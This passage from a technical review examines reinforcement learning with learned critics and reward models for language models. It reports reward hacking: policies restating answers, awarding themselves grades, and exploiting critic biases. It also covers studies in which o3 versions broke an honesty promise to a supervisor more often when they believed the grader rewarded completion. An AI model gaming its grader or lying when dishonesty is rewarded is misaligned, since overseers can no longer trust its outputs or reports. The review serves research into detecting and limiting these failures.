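Even the true success rate can mislead if it is measured on the training problems. In another run, Li and colleagues limited attempts to 1,024 tokens and used the critic's raw score as the reward. Almost no attempts finished at first, and from the first step the average score was about 0.4 above the success rate. Over 144 steps, the success rate on training problems rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but accuracy on competition problems, with a limit of 12,288 tokens, fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

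The success rate on the training problems, measured by a verifier, really did more than triple. The policy got better at reaching an answer within 1,024 tokens but worse at using the tokens available in the tests. Someone who monitored only the training problems, even with a perfect answer key, would have concluded that training was going well.

It is unclear how much of the damage came from the critic, because a verifier under the same limit would also have favoured quick answers, and Li and colleagues did not run that comparison at 1,024 tokens. The initial gap of 0.4 does show that this critic was unfit for the setting before training began, and a small marked sample would have been enough to reveal this.

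### A model that grades itself

A toy experiment with a different kind of learned scorer shows how much the exploit a policy learns can depend on chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own ratings. The model answered a question, mostly about itself or a moral dilemma, and then rated its answer from 0 to 9. GRPO used that rating as the reward for the answer. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly push the model to give high ratings.

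Zhong ran this 60 times, for 600 steps each, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to describe its answer as complete and worth "a full Band 10/10". The last habit is a direct exploit, since the answer contains the grade it is supposed to earn.

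This is weak evidence about critics of reasoning. Most of the questions had no correct answer for the score to track, and the scorer changed along with the policy because they were the same network. But the spread of outcomes calls for caution about the RFPO runs. Li and colleagues ran most of their unsafe rewards only once, and a second run with the same reward might have produced a habit other than restating the answer.

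### A trick or an aim?

Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels: exploiting surface features of the text, making up reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools. Shorter responses, restated answers and self-awarded marks belong to the first and lowest level. A policy can acquire such writing habits without representing the critic at all, because training makes high-scoring text more likely whatever the reason for the score.

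The policy could also learn a more general aim, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. If someone repaired the critic, restating the answer would no longer earn reward, but a policy with the general aim would adapt to whatever the repaired critic rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can lead a model from the habit of restating answers to this general aim, as it comes to represent the evaluator as separate from the task.

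Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested directly for a general aim of seeking reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to recognize because it acts like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measures how much their beliefs about the grader's preferences influence them.

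Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

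The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as after, so the 87 per cent doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying, so its honesty seems to have depended on whether it expected to be rewarded for it.

A second set of tests used preferences with no moral weight, such as whether code should have double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preference tended to gain influence during training when the documents said that the grader and another authority wanted different things. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the difference in their influence changed little. This control makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew only because later versions of the model were better at absorbing documents.

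The result closest to the critic's case comes from Højmark and colleagues, who compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. Training on one kind of trick was thus associated with a much broader responsiveness to graders.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to elicit it, two versions from the o3 run reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but acted on what a grader would reward in 39 to 42 per cent.

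The effect may not be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Both results could be right, since o3 probably went through much more reinforcement learning. A small project may also have missed a modest effect.

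### How a trait spreads

Restating an answer and trying to please a grader can both spread without anyone rewarding them on purpose. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / mean of w

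Here w is the weight that training gives an attempt, and z is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights are the scores of the eight attempts, from 0.91 down to 0.15, and the first, second and fourth attempts restate their answer, then the covariance is 0.10 and the average weight is 0.50. The frequency of restating therefore rises by 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, from 37.5 to 57.5 per cent, even though the second attempt is wrong and the reward doesn't refer to restating. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the traits of language models during GRPO training.

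*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. These measurements are meant to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread, so that developers can act on the cause.

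On this view, whether a policy learns a specific trick or learns to seek reward depends on which more reliably goes with high scores. *Physics of RL* explores this question with a toy mathematical model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards raises scores with every grader, while a habit such as restating the answer raises them only with graders that happen to favour it. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough.

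By that reasoning, the policies in the RFPO runs were more likely to learn a trick. The runs used a single critic and a single kind of problem, so one habit could raise the score almost everywhere. Responses drifted shorter or longer depending on the correction, which fits this explanation. But a policy that aimed for high scores from its critic would have drifted the same way, so the drift doesn't show which of the two the policies learned.

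Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research studied a frozen value critic, but the test with invented documents would work on one. Researchers could teach two copies of an RFPO policy opposite beliefs about whether the critic prefers long solutions, and do the same with two copies of the starting policy. They could then check whether training on the critic had widened the difference in solution length between copies with opposite beliefs.

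## Does the critic stay accurate as the policy changes?

A critic that ranks the starting policy's attempts well may rank a later policy's attempts badly. For example, if the policy learns to repair a certain mistake, a frozen critic will underrate every unfinished attempt that contains that mistake. A finished solution is right or wrong regardless of which policy wrote it, so the only danger there is that the new policy writes text unfamiliar to the critic, which the critic may misjudge.

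Two studies seem to disagree about how much the critic needs retraining as the policy changes. TEMPO alternates between training the policy on unlabelled problems and retraining the critic on labelled ones. When Zhang and colleagues froze the critic instead, the policy kept pace with the full method for about 100 iterations, then stopped improving while the full method continued to improve. They call retraining necessary for sustained improvement. In RFPO, however, Li and colleagues found no significant decline in their frozen critic's ranking over 310 steps, as long as the policy stayed healthy.

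### How TEMPO works

Nobody has marked the policy's attempts at an unlabelled problem, so TEMPO treats correctness as an unobserved variable. The goal is to raise the log-probability that the policy writes a correct solution, averaged over problems. For one problem x, it is

J = log Σ_y P(correct | x, y) · π(y | x)

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard statistical method for such cases. It alternates between estimating what is unobserved and refitting the model to that estimate. It uses a second distribution over attempts, q, and the fact that for any q

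J ≥ Σ_y q(y) · log [P(correct | x, y) · π(y | x) / q(y)]

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from P(y | x, correct), the distribution of attempts given that they are correct, so it is zero when q equals that distribution.

Suppose the policy can write only two solutions to the counting problem, one ending in 400 (60 per cent of the time) and one ending in 301 (40 per cent), and their chances of being correct are 0.9 and 0.1. The total chance of success is 0.58, so J = log 0.58 = −0.54. If q matches the policy's 60 and 40 per cent, the lower bound is −0.98. Weighting each solution by its chance of being correct changes q to 93 and 7 per cent, which raises the bound to −0.54, the same as J.

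Each TEMPO iteration has two steps:

1. Expectation: the policy attempts labelled problems, a verifier marks the attempts, and the critic learns to predict the marks. The critic's score at the last token then stands in for P(correct | x, y), which gives q.
2. Maximization: the policy attempts unlabelled problems, the critic scores the attempts, and training raises the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its score. The critic's earlier values serve as the baseline.

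In the example, a policy that fitted q perfectly would have a 93 per cent chance of writing the solution ending in 400. Its expected score would rise from 0.58 to 0.84.

### What the derivation doesn't guarantee

A full EM iteration can't lower J, because the expectation step makes the bound equal to J and the maximization step can only raise the bound. But TEMPO uses the critic's score in place of the true probability of correctness, so the guarantee applies only to the expected score. If the critic mistakenly gave 0.1 to the solution ending in 400 and 0.9 to the other, the same iteration would raise the expected score from 0.42 to 0.79 while reducing the share of solutions ending in 400 from 60 to 14 per cent.

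Retraining the critic should make such mistakes rarer, but it learns from labelled problems and then scores attempts at other, harder ones. The derivation doesn't show that a critic that is accurate on the labelled problems will also be accurate on the harder ones.

It also doesn't show that the critic needs retraining. P(correct | x, y) is a property of the text and doesn't change when the policy does. If the critic is accurate, the expectation step only has to reweight the new attempts, which a frozen critic can also do. The case for retraining therefore depends on the experiment.

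TEMPO also departs from the derivation by not dividing each problem's weights by the policy's chance of solving it. An exact gradient of J would include this division, so a problem with a 5 per cent chance would count ten times as much as one with a 50 per cent chance. Without it, TEMPO maximizes the average score rather than the average logarithm. Zhang and colleagues say they have no proof that the alternation converges.

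TEMPO attributes the frozen critic's plateau to its inability to judge the policy's more sophisticated solutions. That is plausible, but the paper's evidence is the policy's accuracy, and it doesn't report how well the frozen critic ranked attempts at each stage. Retraining also gives the critic more labelled examples, which could improve it even if the policy didn't change. In the run that produced the RFPO critic, within-problem AUC was still rising at the end, from 0.824 at step 700 to 0.837 at step 800 and 0.842 at step 900. Training TEMPO's critic for longer on attempts by the starting policy alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

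### What drifted in RFPO

To measure the ranking directly, Li and colleagues used the frozen critic to score 1,024 training attempts at each of several points in a run, then fitted a straight line to the resulting AUCs. The t statistic below is the line's slope divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 usually count as significant.

| Run | Change in AUC per 100 steps | t |
|---|---|---|
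| PPO, all labels | +0.002 | 0.44 |
| RFPO, half labels | +0.001 | 0.28 |
| RFPO, no labels, one run | +0.001 | 0.11 |
| RFPO, no labels, another run | −0.006 | −0.79 |
| No threshold, 34% length correction | +0.005 | 1.20 |
| No threshold, 56% length correction | −0.010 | −2.89 |

The critic's AUC declined significantly in only one run, where the policy learned to restate its answer until it hit the token limit. In that run, AUC fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, as the share of attempts that finished fell from 36 to 2 per cent.

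The test could easily have missed a decline in the other runs. One had a slope of −0.006 with a t of −0.79, which implies a standard error of about 0.008. The true decline in that run could therefore have been 0.02 per 100 steps, twice the decline that was significant. The AUCs also appear to be pooled over all problems, so they could stay high while the ranking of attempts at the same problem got worse. Li and colleagues scored only two of their three label-free runs this way.

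The threshold became outdated. At the start of the label-free runs, the share of attempts that received a reward was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The rewarded share rose by roughly five or six points, but only one or two of those points came from more correct answers. In the healthy runs, the raw score that best separated right from wrong attempts moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the deployed threshold stayed at 0.5215.

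On the calibration sample, the reward disagreed with the verifier on 6.6 per cent of attempts. About half of these were wrong attempts that earned a reward, and the rest were correct attempts that did not. If the second kind of error stayed constant and all of the later increase in disagreement came from the first, then by a rough calculation the share of wrong attempts that earned a reward rose from about 7 to about 18 per cent.

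If the order of the scores still holds, refitting the threshold on another few hundred marked attempts is enough to correct this kind of drift, although Li and colleagues fitted theirs only once. The drift also depends on the initial fit. In the run with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which had its own threshold and a stronger length correction, the excess averaged 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 to 3.0 in the main label-free runs.

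### Labels for half of the attempts

In the half-labelled run, either the verifier or the critic, chosen at random, scored each attempt. This halves the effect of the critic's errors on the reward. A wrong attempt that the critic accepts earns 0.5 on average instead of 1, and a correct attempt that it rejects earns 0.5 instead of 0.

It also slowed the drift. Among attempts the critic scored, the share rewarded ended 2.6 percentage points above the share that were correct, about half the gap in the label-free runs. A habit that improves only the critic's ranking is rewarded less often, so the policy is less likely to learn it.

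The half-labelled policy averaged 23.1 per cent on AIME 2026 over the last ten tests, compared with 22.5 for PPO with all labels and 22.1 for the label-free runs. On AMC 2023, the corresponding figures were 74.5, 74.7 and 72.3. There was only one half-labelled run, and the differences are small.

Calling this "half labels" also overstates the saving. The random choice was made separately for each of the eight attempts at a problem, so the chance that none of them needed the verifier was 1 in 256, and nearly every problem still needed a reference answer. Using the verifier on only half of the problems would halve the number of reference answers needed, but Li and colleagues didn't test this, and nothing would directly correct the critic's mistakes on the other half of the problems.

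### Why the two studies disagree

| | RFPO | TEMPO with a frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's training problems | Apparently the set the critic learned from | Competition problems new to the critic |
| Reward | 1 or 0, after a length correction | The critic's score itself |
| Maximum response length | 5,120 tokens | About 16,000 tokens |
| Updates per batch of attempts | 1 | 4 |
| Evidence about the critic | Its AUC on the policy's attempts | The policy's accuracy |

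The findings may not conflict, because a critic can keep the same AUC after the policy stops learning from it. RFPO's label-free policies also improved by only one or two points on their training problems, so their critic scored attempts much like the ones it was trained on. That critic had trained for 100 steps before the policy started training. The full TEMPO method raised accuracy on its training problems by about 12 points on average, so its policies probably changed more.

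The choice of problems could explain a real difference in how long the critics stayed accurate. If RFPO's critic had partly memorized that the answer to the counting problem is 400, that knowledge would stay valid no matter how the policy's writing changed. On a new problem, a critic has to judge the reasoning, which changes during training.

Continuous rewards, long responses and several updates per batch could all move the policy more quickly away from text the critic is familiar with. RFPO's most accurate run with a continuous reward peaked at step 110, close to where TEMPO's frozen critic stopped helping. But the full TEMPO method kept improving with the same reward, length limit and number of updates, so these factors can't explain the plateau unless the critic is also frozen. TEMPO doesn't use a threshold, so an outdated one can't explain the plateau either.

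The most likely explanations seem to be the difference in problems and how much the policy changed. Training an RFPO policy on problems its critic had never seen and tracking within-problem AUC would settle the question.

### Evidence from other scorers

A third experiment somewhat supports the idea that difficult problems matter more than the number of training steps. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on the scores of a frozen judge with about 27 billion, which their company, FuturixAI, built. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 marked responses from other models, so it had no training on this policy's attempts. Over 100 steps and 25,600 attempts, its scores differed from actual success rates by 0.074 on average, and the gap between average score and accuracy stayed stable.

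The judge became overconfident when training used only problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave an average score of 0.28 when 17 per cent of attempts were correct. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on a standard maths test, but a policy trained with the answer key improved more. The judge is a general-purpose model much larger than the policy, so its stability over 100 steps may not apply to a critic that started as a copy of the policy.

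A frozen critic did much worse in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026). The paper's 105-million-parameter model starts from random numbers, refines the representations of all the tokens together over many steps, and turns them into words only at the end. The representations can change by tiny amounts, so training can follow the slope of the critic's estimate, as in robot control.

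The task was to make 24 from four given numbers, and the starting policy succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept retraining the critic's output layers on newly verified attempts, the policy's success rate peaked at 58.2 per cent and ended at 57.5 per cent. When they kept the critic frozen, the success rate peaked at 49.3 per cent and ended at 0.5 per cent. The frozen critic eventually predicted near-certain success for attempts that all failed.

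Before the collapse, choosing the attempt the critic ranked highest gave a correct answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a random choice. High accuracy on the starting policy's attempts therefore doesn't show how long a critic will stay accurate. The collapse was probably so complete because this model can move directly towards whatever the critic overrates.

Retraining more of the critic wasn't better, though. When Han and colleagues also updated the rest of it, accuracy didn't collapse, but it peaked at only 49.7 per cent.

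### Training the critic on stronger policies

Another approach is to show the critic in advance the kind of text a better policy will write. DVPO takes a related approach, giving its critic samples of the current policy's answers. *S3AC* instead changes the training data, pooling attempts that policies of different strengths made in earlier experiments.

Long solutions show why this could help. Of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0 per cent were correct. After 1,600 training steps, 61.8 per cent of responses that long were correct. A critic that has seen only the starting policy's attempts can learn that very long solutions are nearly always wrong. If it stays frozen, it will penalize the policy for learning to use long solutions well.

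The researchers compared two critics for a 35-billion-parameter model. One was trained on attempts by many policies, and the other started with attempts by the initial policy alone. The first critic made better predictions early in the policy's training, and the policy trained with it finished with an average of 80.78 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.86 per cent for the policy trained with the second.

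That difference of 0.92 points is weak evidence that variety helps. The first critic learned from 327,680 attempts and the second from 65,536, and the first set contained nearly ten times as many tokens. The researchers also didn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

A verifier supplied the reward throughout, and both critics kept learning from it. The gap between their predictions narrowed as the second critic caught up. Frozen critics couldn't catch up, so varied data might matter more for them, but the study didn't test this. The method also needs attempts by policies stronger than the one about to start training. A developer may have these in records of earlier runs, but they don't exist for someone training a model more capable than any available.

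### Sampling where the critic is probably wrong

Retraining takes fewer new results if each one improves the critic more. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to collect results for agents that work through long tasks, such as searching a collection of documents. When an agent's record grows too long, the agent summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The policy can try again from any of these summaries, and FOCUS picks the one where one more continuation should most reduce the error in the estimated value.

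Let v be the critic's estimate at a point, N the number of continuations already completed from there, and m the share that succeeded. With the settings in the study, FOCUS first combines the estimate and the results, counting the critic as one observation:

μ = (v + N · m) / (1 + N)

It then estimates the critic's squared error and the variance of the next result:

e² = (v − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/(N + 2) and σ² = μ(1 − μ)

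The priority of another continuation is

g = [2e² + (N − 1)σ²] / (1 + N)³

Suppose the critic scores a point 0.9 and the only continuation from it fails. Then μ is 0.45 and the priority is 0.071. If that continuation had succeeded, the priority would be 0.005. If the critic had scored the point 0.5, the priority would be 0.031 after either result. FOCUS therefore favours points where a result contradicts a confident score over points scored near 0.5. Dividing by (1 + N)³ quickly lowers a point's priority as results accumulate.

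The continuations' average results become training targets for the critic, and combining them with the critic's estimates gives the values used to train the policy. In the example, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after the first continuation fails, and to 0.30 if a second also fails. The critic's ranking of a small set of test points on a code-search task improved steadily during training.

A nine-billion-parameter model trained with FOCUS answered 55.4 per cent of document-search questions correctly, compared with 48.2 per cent for GRPO and 46.6 per cent for VinePPO under the same limit on generation per step. On legal reasoning, FOCUS scored 56.5 per cent, GRPO 52.4 and VinePPO 49.4.

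Jiang and colleagues also tested changing only the sampling rule on the legal tasks. Choosing points at random gave 52.7 per cent, about the same as GRPO. A rule that favours points likely to produce both successes and failures gave 55.9 per cent, nearly as good as FOCUS. Using either rule instead of choosing at random seems to matter more than which of the two is used.

Every continuation in FOCUS ends in a real outcome reward, so the method reduces the critic's errors but still needs a verifier. In a mostly label-free run, a similar rule might determine which attempts to label, but the critic's confident mistakes would go undetected until some labels contradicted them.

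## Which constraints stop the policy from degrading?

Retraining the critic and mixing in real marks make the reward more accurate. Other measures limit how much the policy can gain from the critic's errors without correcting them. They restrict how much the policy can change overall or in one update, how much reward a high score can bring, or how long training lasts.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

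The most common constraint charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the critic's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own attempts, so it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference policy rarely would.

This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of every possible attempt by exp(r/β), call the sum of the results Z, and divide by Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

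π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

Exponential weighting uses the same factor, exp(r/β), with β as the temperature. But each round of exponential weighting starts from the latest policy, so the effects compound over repeated rounds. The penalty is always measured against the same fixed policy, so its optimum does not change however long training lasts.

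Suppose 1 per cent of the reference policy's attempts use a trick that raises the critic's score by 1 point without making the answer more likely to be right, and all other attempts get the same score as each other. The best policy's odds of using the trick are then exp(1/β) times the reference policy's.

| β | Share of attempts that use the trick | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
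| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The change is abrupt, and the trick makes up more than half of all attempts once β falls below about 0.22. A critic that estimates probabilities rarely produces a gap larger than 1 point, so β = 1 is safe here, but it would also prevent most learning. The penalty applies equally to the trick and to a correct solution, so a correct solution that starts at 1 per cent of attempts and deserves its extra point would also rise to only 2.7 per cent.

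*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, similarly points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their final probabilities depends only on their scores, even if the scores are wrong. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a penalized policy comes close to the best possible results only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good, and lowering the penalty weight β to allow more improvement can let the policy exploit the proxy again.

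### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty can fail completely if the critic occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

Suppose the chance that the critic overrates an attempt by more than t points is 1/t³. It then overrates one attempt in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such attempts 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead writes attempts overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. A policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by relying on ever rarer and larger errors. Nearly all of its attempts are the same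 as before, so their real quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises real quality without limit. They concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. For example, a bias towards short solutions depends on length, which is itself related to correctness.

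Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies by examining the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chat, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for that reward model. Nobody has run the same test on a value critic like the one in RFPO.

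More recent proposals replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref − 1)². KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared squares it, so making a very rare text common becomes extremely expensive. In the example with 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so rarer errors cost more instead of less. A general inequality explains why this helps:

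(change in the average error)² ≤ χ² · Var(error)

If the critic's errors on the reference policy's attempts have finite variance, limiting the trained policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy limits how much those errors can inflate the score. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control with learned rewards, credits earlier work with proving that χ² penalties give guarantees that KL penalties cannot.

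*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a penalty of this type by assuming only that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy, and training the policy for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The penalty's strength is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 when r = 0.9 and 1.73 when r = 0.5, so a less accurate critic needs a stronger penalty.

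Chi-squared penalties also make it harder to learn rare correct solutions. Raising such a solution's probability from 1 to 50 per cent gives a KL divergence of 1.6 but a chi-squared divergence of 24.

### Choosing among N attempts

Choosing the highest-scoring of N attempts limits movement without a penalty. For any attempt, let u be the share of the sampling policy's attempts that score lower. For a random attempt, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the sampling policy is

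∫ N · uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N · uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the formula that Gao and colleagues used, and it gives about 1.2 for N = 8. They and many others treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is very unlikely, as long solutions are.

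The bound holds for any scores the critic gives, because only their order matters. If the trick from the earlier example always gets the top score, it wins whenever at least one of the eight attempts uses it, which happens 7.7 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether the critic overrates the trick by 0.1 points or by 1,000.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this limit in medicine. Every four hours, a language model reads a patient's vital signs and laboratory results and proposes doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), each at one of five levels, for 25 possible combinations. It learned to do this by imitating clinicians' choices in hospital records. The system samples eight proposals, and a frozen critic, trained on whether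 recorded patients survived, chooses one. The critic can therefore move the treatment policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.2 from the imitating model at each decision.

The system had an estimated value of 0.881 on the records of 500 other patients, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians. On this scale, survival counts as almost 1 and death as almost −1. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.091 to 0.300. Using four proposals instead of eight gave similar results.

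These estimates come from past cases, not from treating anyone, and they are fragile. For a version of the system without one of its safeguards, the same method estimated a value of 1.022, which is higher than any policy can achieve. At a second hospital, the estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

Pei and colleagues also let the critic choose freely from all 25 combinations. Their evaluation weights each recorded decision by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make it than the clinicians were, and caps extreme weights. When the critic chose freely, 91.8 per cent of the weights hit the cap, compared with 47 to 48 per cent when it chose from eight proposals. This made the freely chosen treatments much harder to check against the records. But limiting the critic to eight proposals doesn't guarantee good evidence for a treatment either,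 since the language model may propose something that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients.

Pei and colleagues never train the language model on the critic's choices, so the same limit applies at every decision. Digi-Q trains the policy to imitate the selected actions, and the bound for one round doesn't cover repeated rounds. If a policy learns to reproduce best-of-eight selection perfectly and the critic then selects from its new attempts, the second round starts where the first one ended. Three rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-512, which has a bound of 5.2. Over those three rounds, the share of attempts that use the trick rises from 1 per cent to 7.7, then 47, then 99.4 per cent.

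Even one round of training may exceed the bound, because a network trained to imitate selected actions also generalizes from them. Bai and colleagues trained a policy with best-of-16 selection, and it ended at a KL divergence of 3.28 from the stored behaviour, above the one-round bound of 1.84. The comparison is rough because the bound limits divergence from the policy that proposed the actions, not from the stored data.

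### Clipping and the size of updates

PPO limits how much the policy changes while it learns from one batch of attempts. It often updates the weights several times on the same batch, so the policy gradually departs from the version that wrote the attempts. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability under that earlier version, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

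min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually about 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising the probability to 0.60 but no further. If the advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering it to 0.40 but no further.

The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. When a rare token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 1 per cent of the total probability has moved. Clipping doesn't apply when a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, even though 19 per cent has moved. They instead estimate the change in the distribution directly. *Clipping-Free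 Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence and that other implementation details matter more.

Even a perfect limit on each batch wouldn't limit the total change, because each batch starts from the policy the previous one produced. A token whose probability grows by a fifth with each batch goes from 1 to 95 per cent in 25 batches.

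Making fewer updates per batch is a simpler precaution. Li and colleagues examined their 74 training runs that lasted at least 60 steps. They counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy fell below 0.35 times or rose above 1.8 times its starting value. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. All 25 single-update runs that used 1,024 attempts per batch were stable.

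Clipping can't explain this stability. With one update per batch, the policy being updated is the same one that wrote the attempts, so the probability ratio is 1 and clipping never applies. Li and colleagues attribute the stability to small steps averaged over many attempts. Gradient sizes late in training support this explanation. The median was 0.10 in the stable group of 25 and between 0.27 and 0.89 in the groups with several updates per batch.

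The runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits, clipping ranges and rewards. The starting policy and clipping range probably don't matter much, since the failures with several updates per batch came from three different starting policies, and all eight multiple-update runs with the final clipping range failed. The reward is harder to rule out, because the stable group of 25 includes the runs with the final, calibrated reward, and none of the eight single-update failures used it. Those eight single-update runs also had smaller batches. Runs with several updates per batch also changed the weights more often in the same number of steps, so they had more opportunity to fail.

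Limiting training to one update per batch doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on an arithmetic game whose answers a program can check. With one update per batch, the model improved at first and then collapsed during an 800-step run, and adding a small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. The reward was accurate, so a faulty critic can't have been the cause. The main RFPO runs lasted 310 to 378 steps, which may have been too short for a late collapse to appear.

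The remedy is to skip attempts whose average probability per token under the policy is already above about 0.86. A given change in a probability p adds to the KL divergence in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the same change adds about 13 times as much at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5. With this filter, training remained stable for all 800 steps.

Small updates mainly slow the policy down, so it can still reach an exploit that the critic overrates. The RFPO run in which the policy learned to restate its answer up to the token limit used one update per batch. That run was stable by Li and colleagues' criterion, because the policy's entropy hardly changed.

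### Capping the reward

Li and colleagues used no KL penalty. They instead changed the reward so that the policy would gain less from the critic's bias towards short solutions.

The length correction is based on 512 attempts that a verifier marked correct or wrong, divided into ten groups by length. Each group's correction is the mean of two differences. The first is the average score of the group's correct attempts minus the average of all correct attempts, and the second is the same difference for wrong attempts. The correction is subtracted from every score in the group. Suppose correct attempts average 0.80 overall and 0.90 in the shortest group, while wrong attempts average 0.20 overall and 0.32 in the shortest group. The differences are 0.10 and 0.12, so the correction for that group is 0.11.

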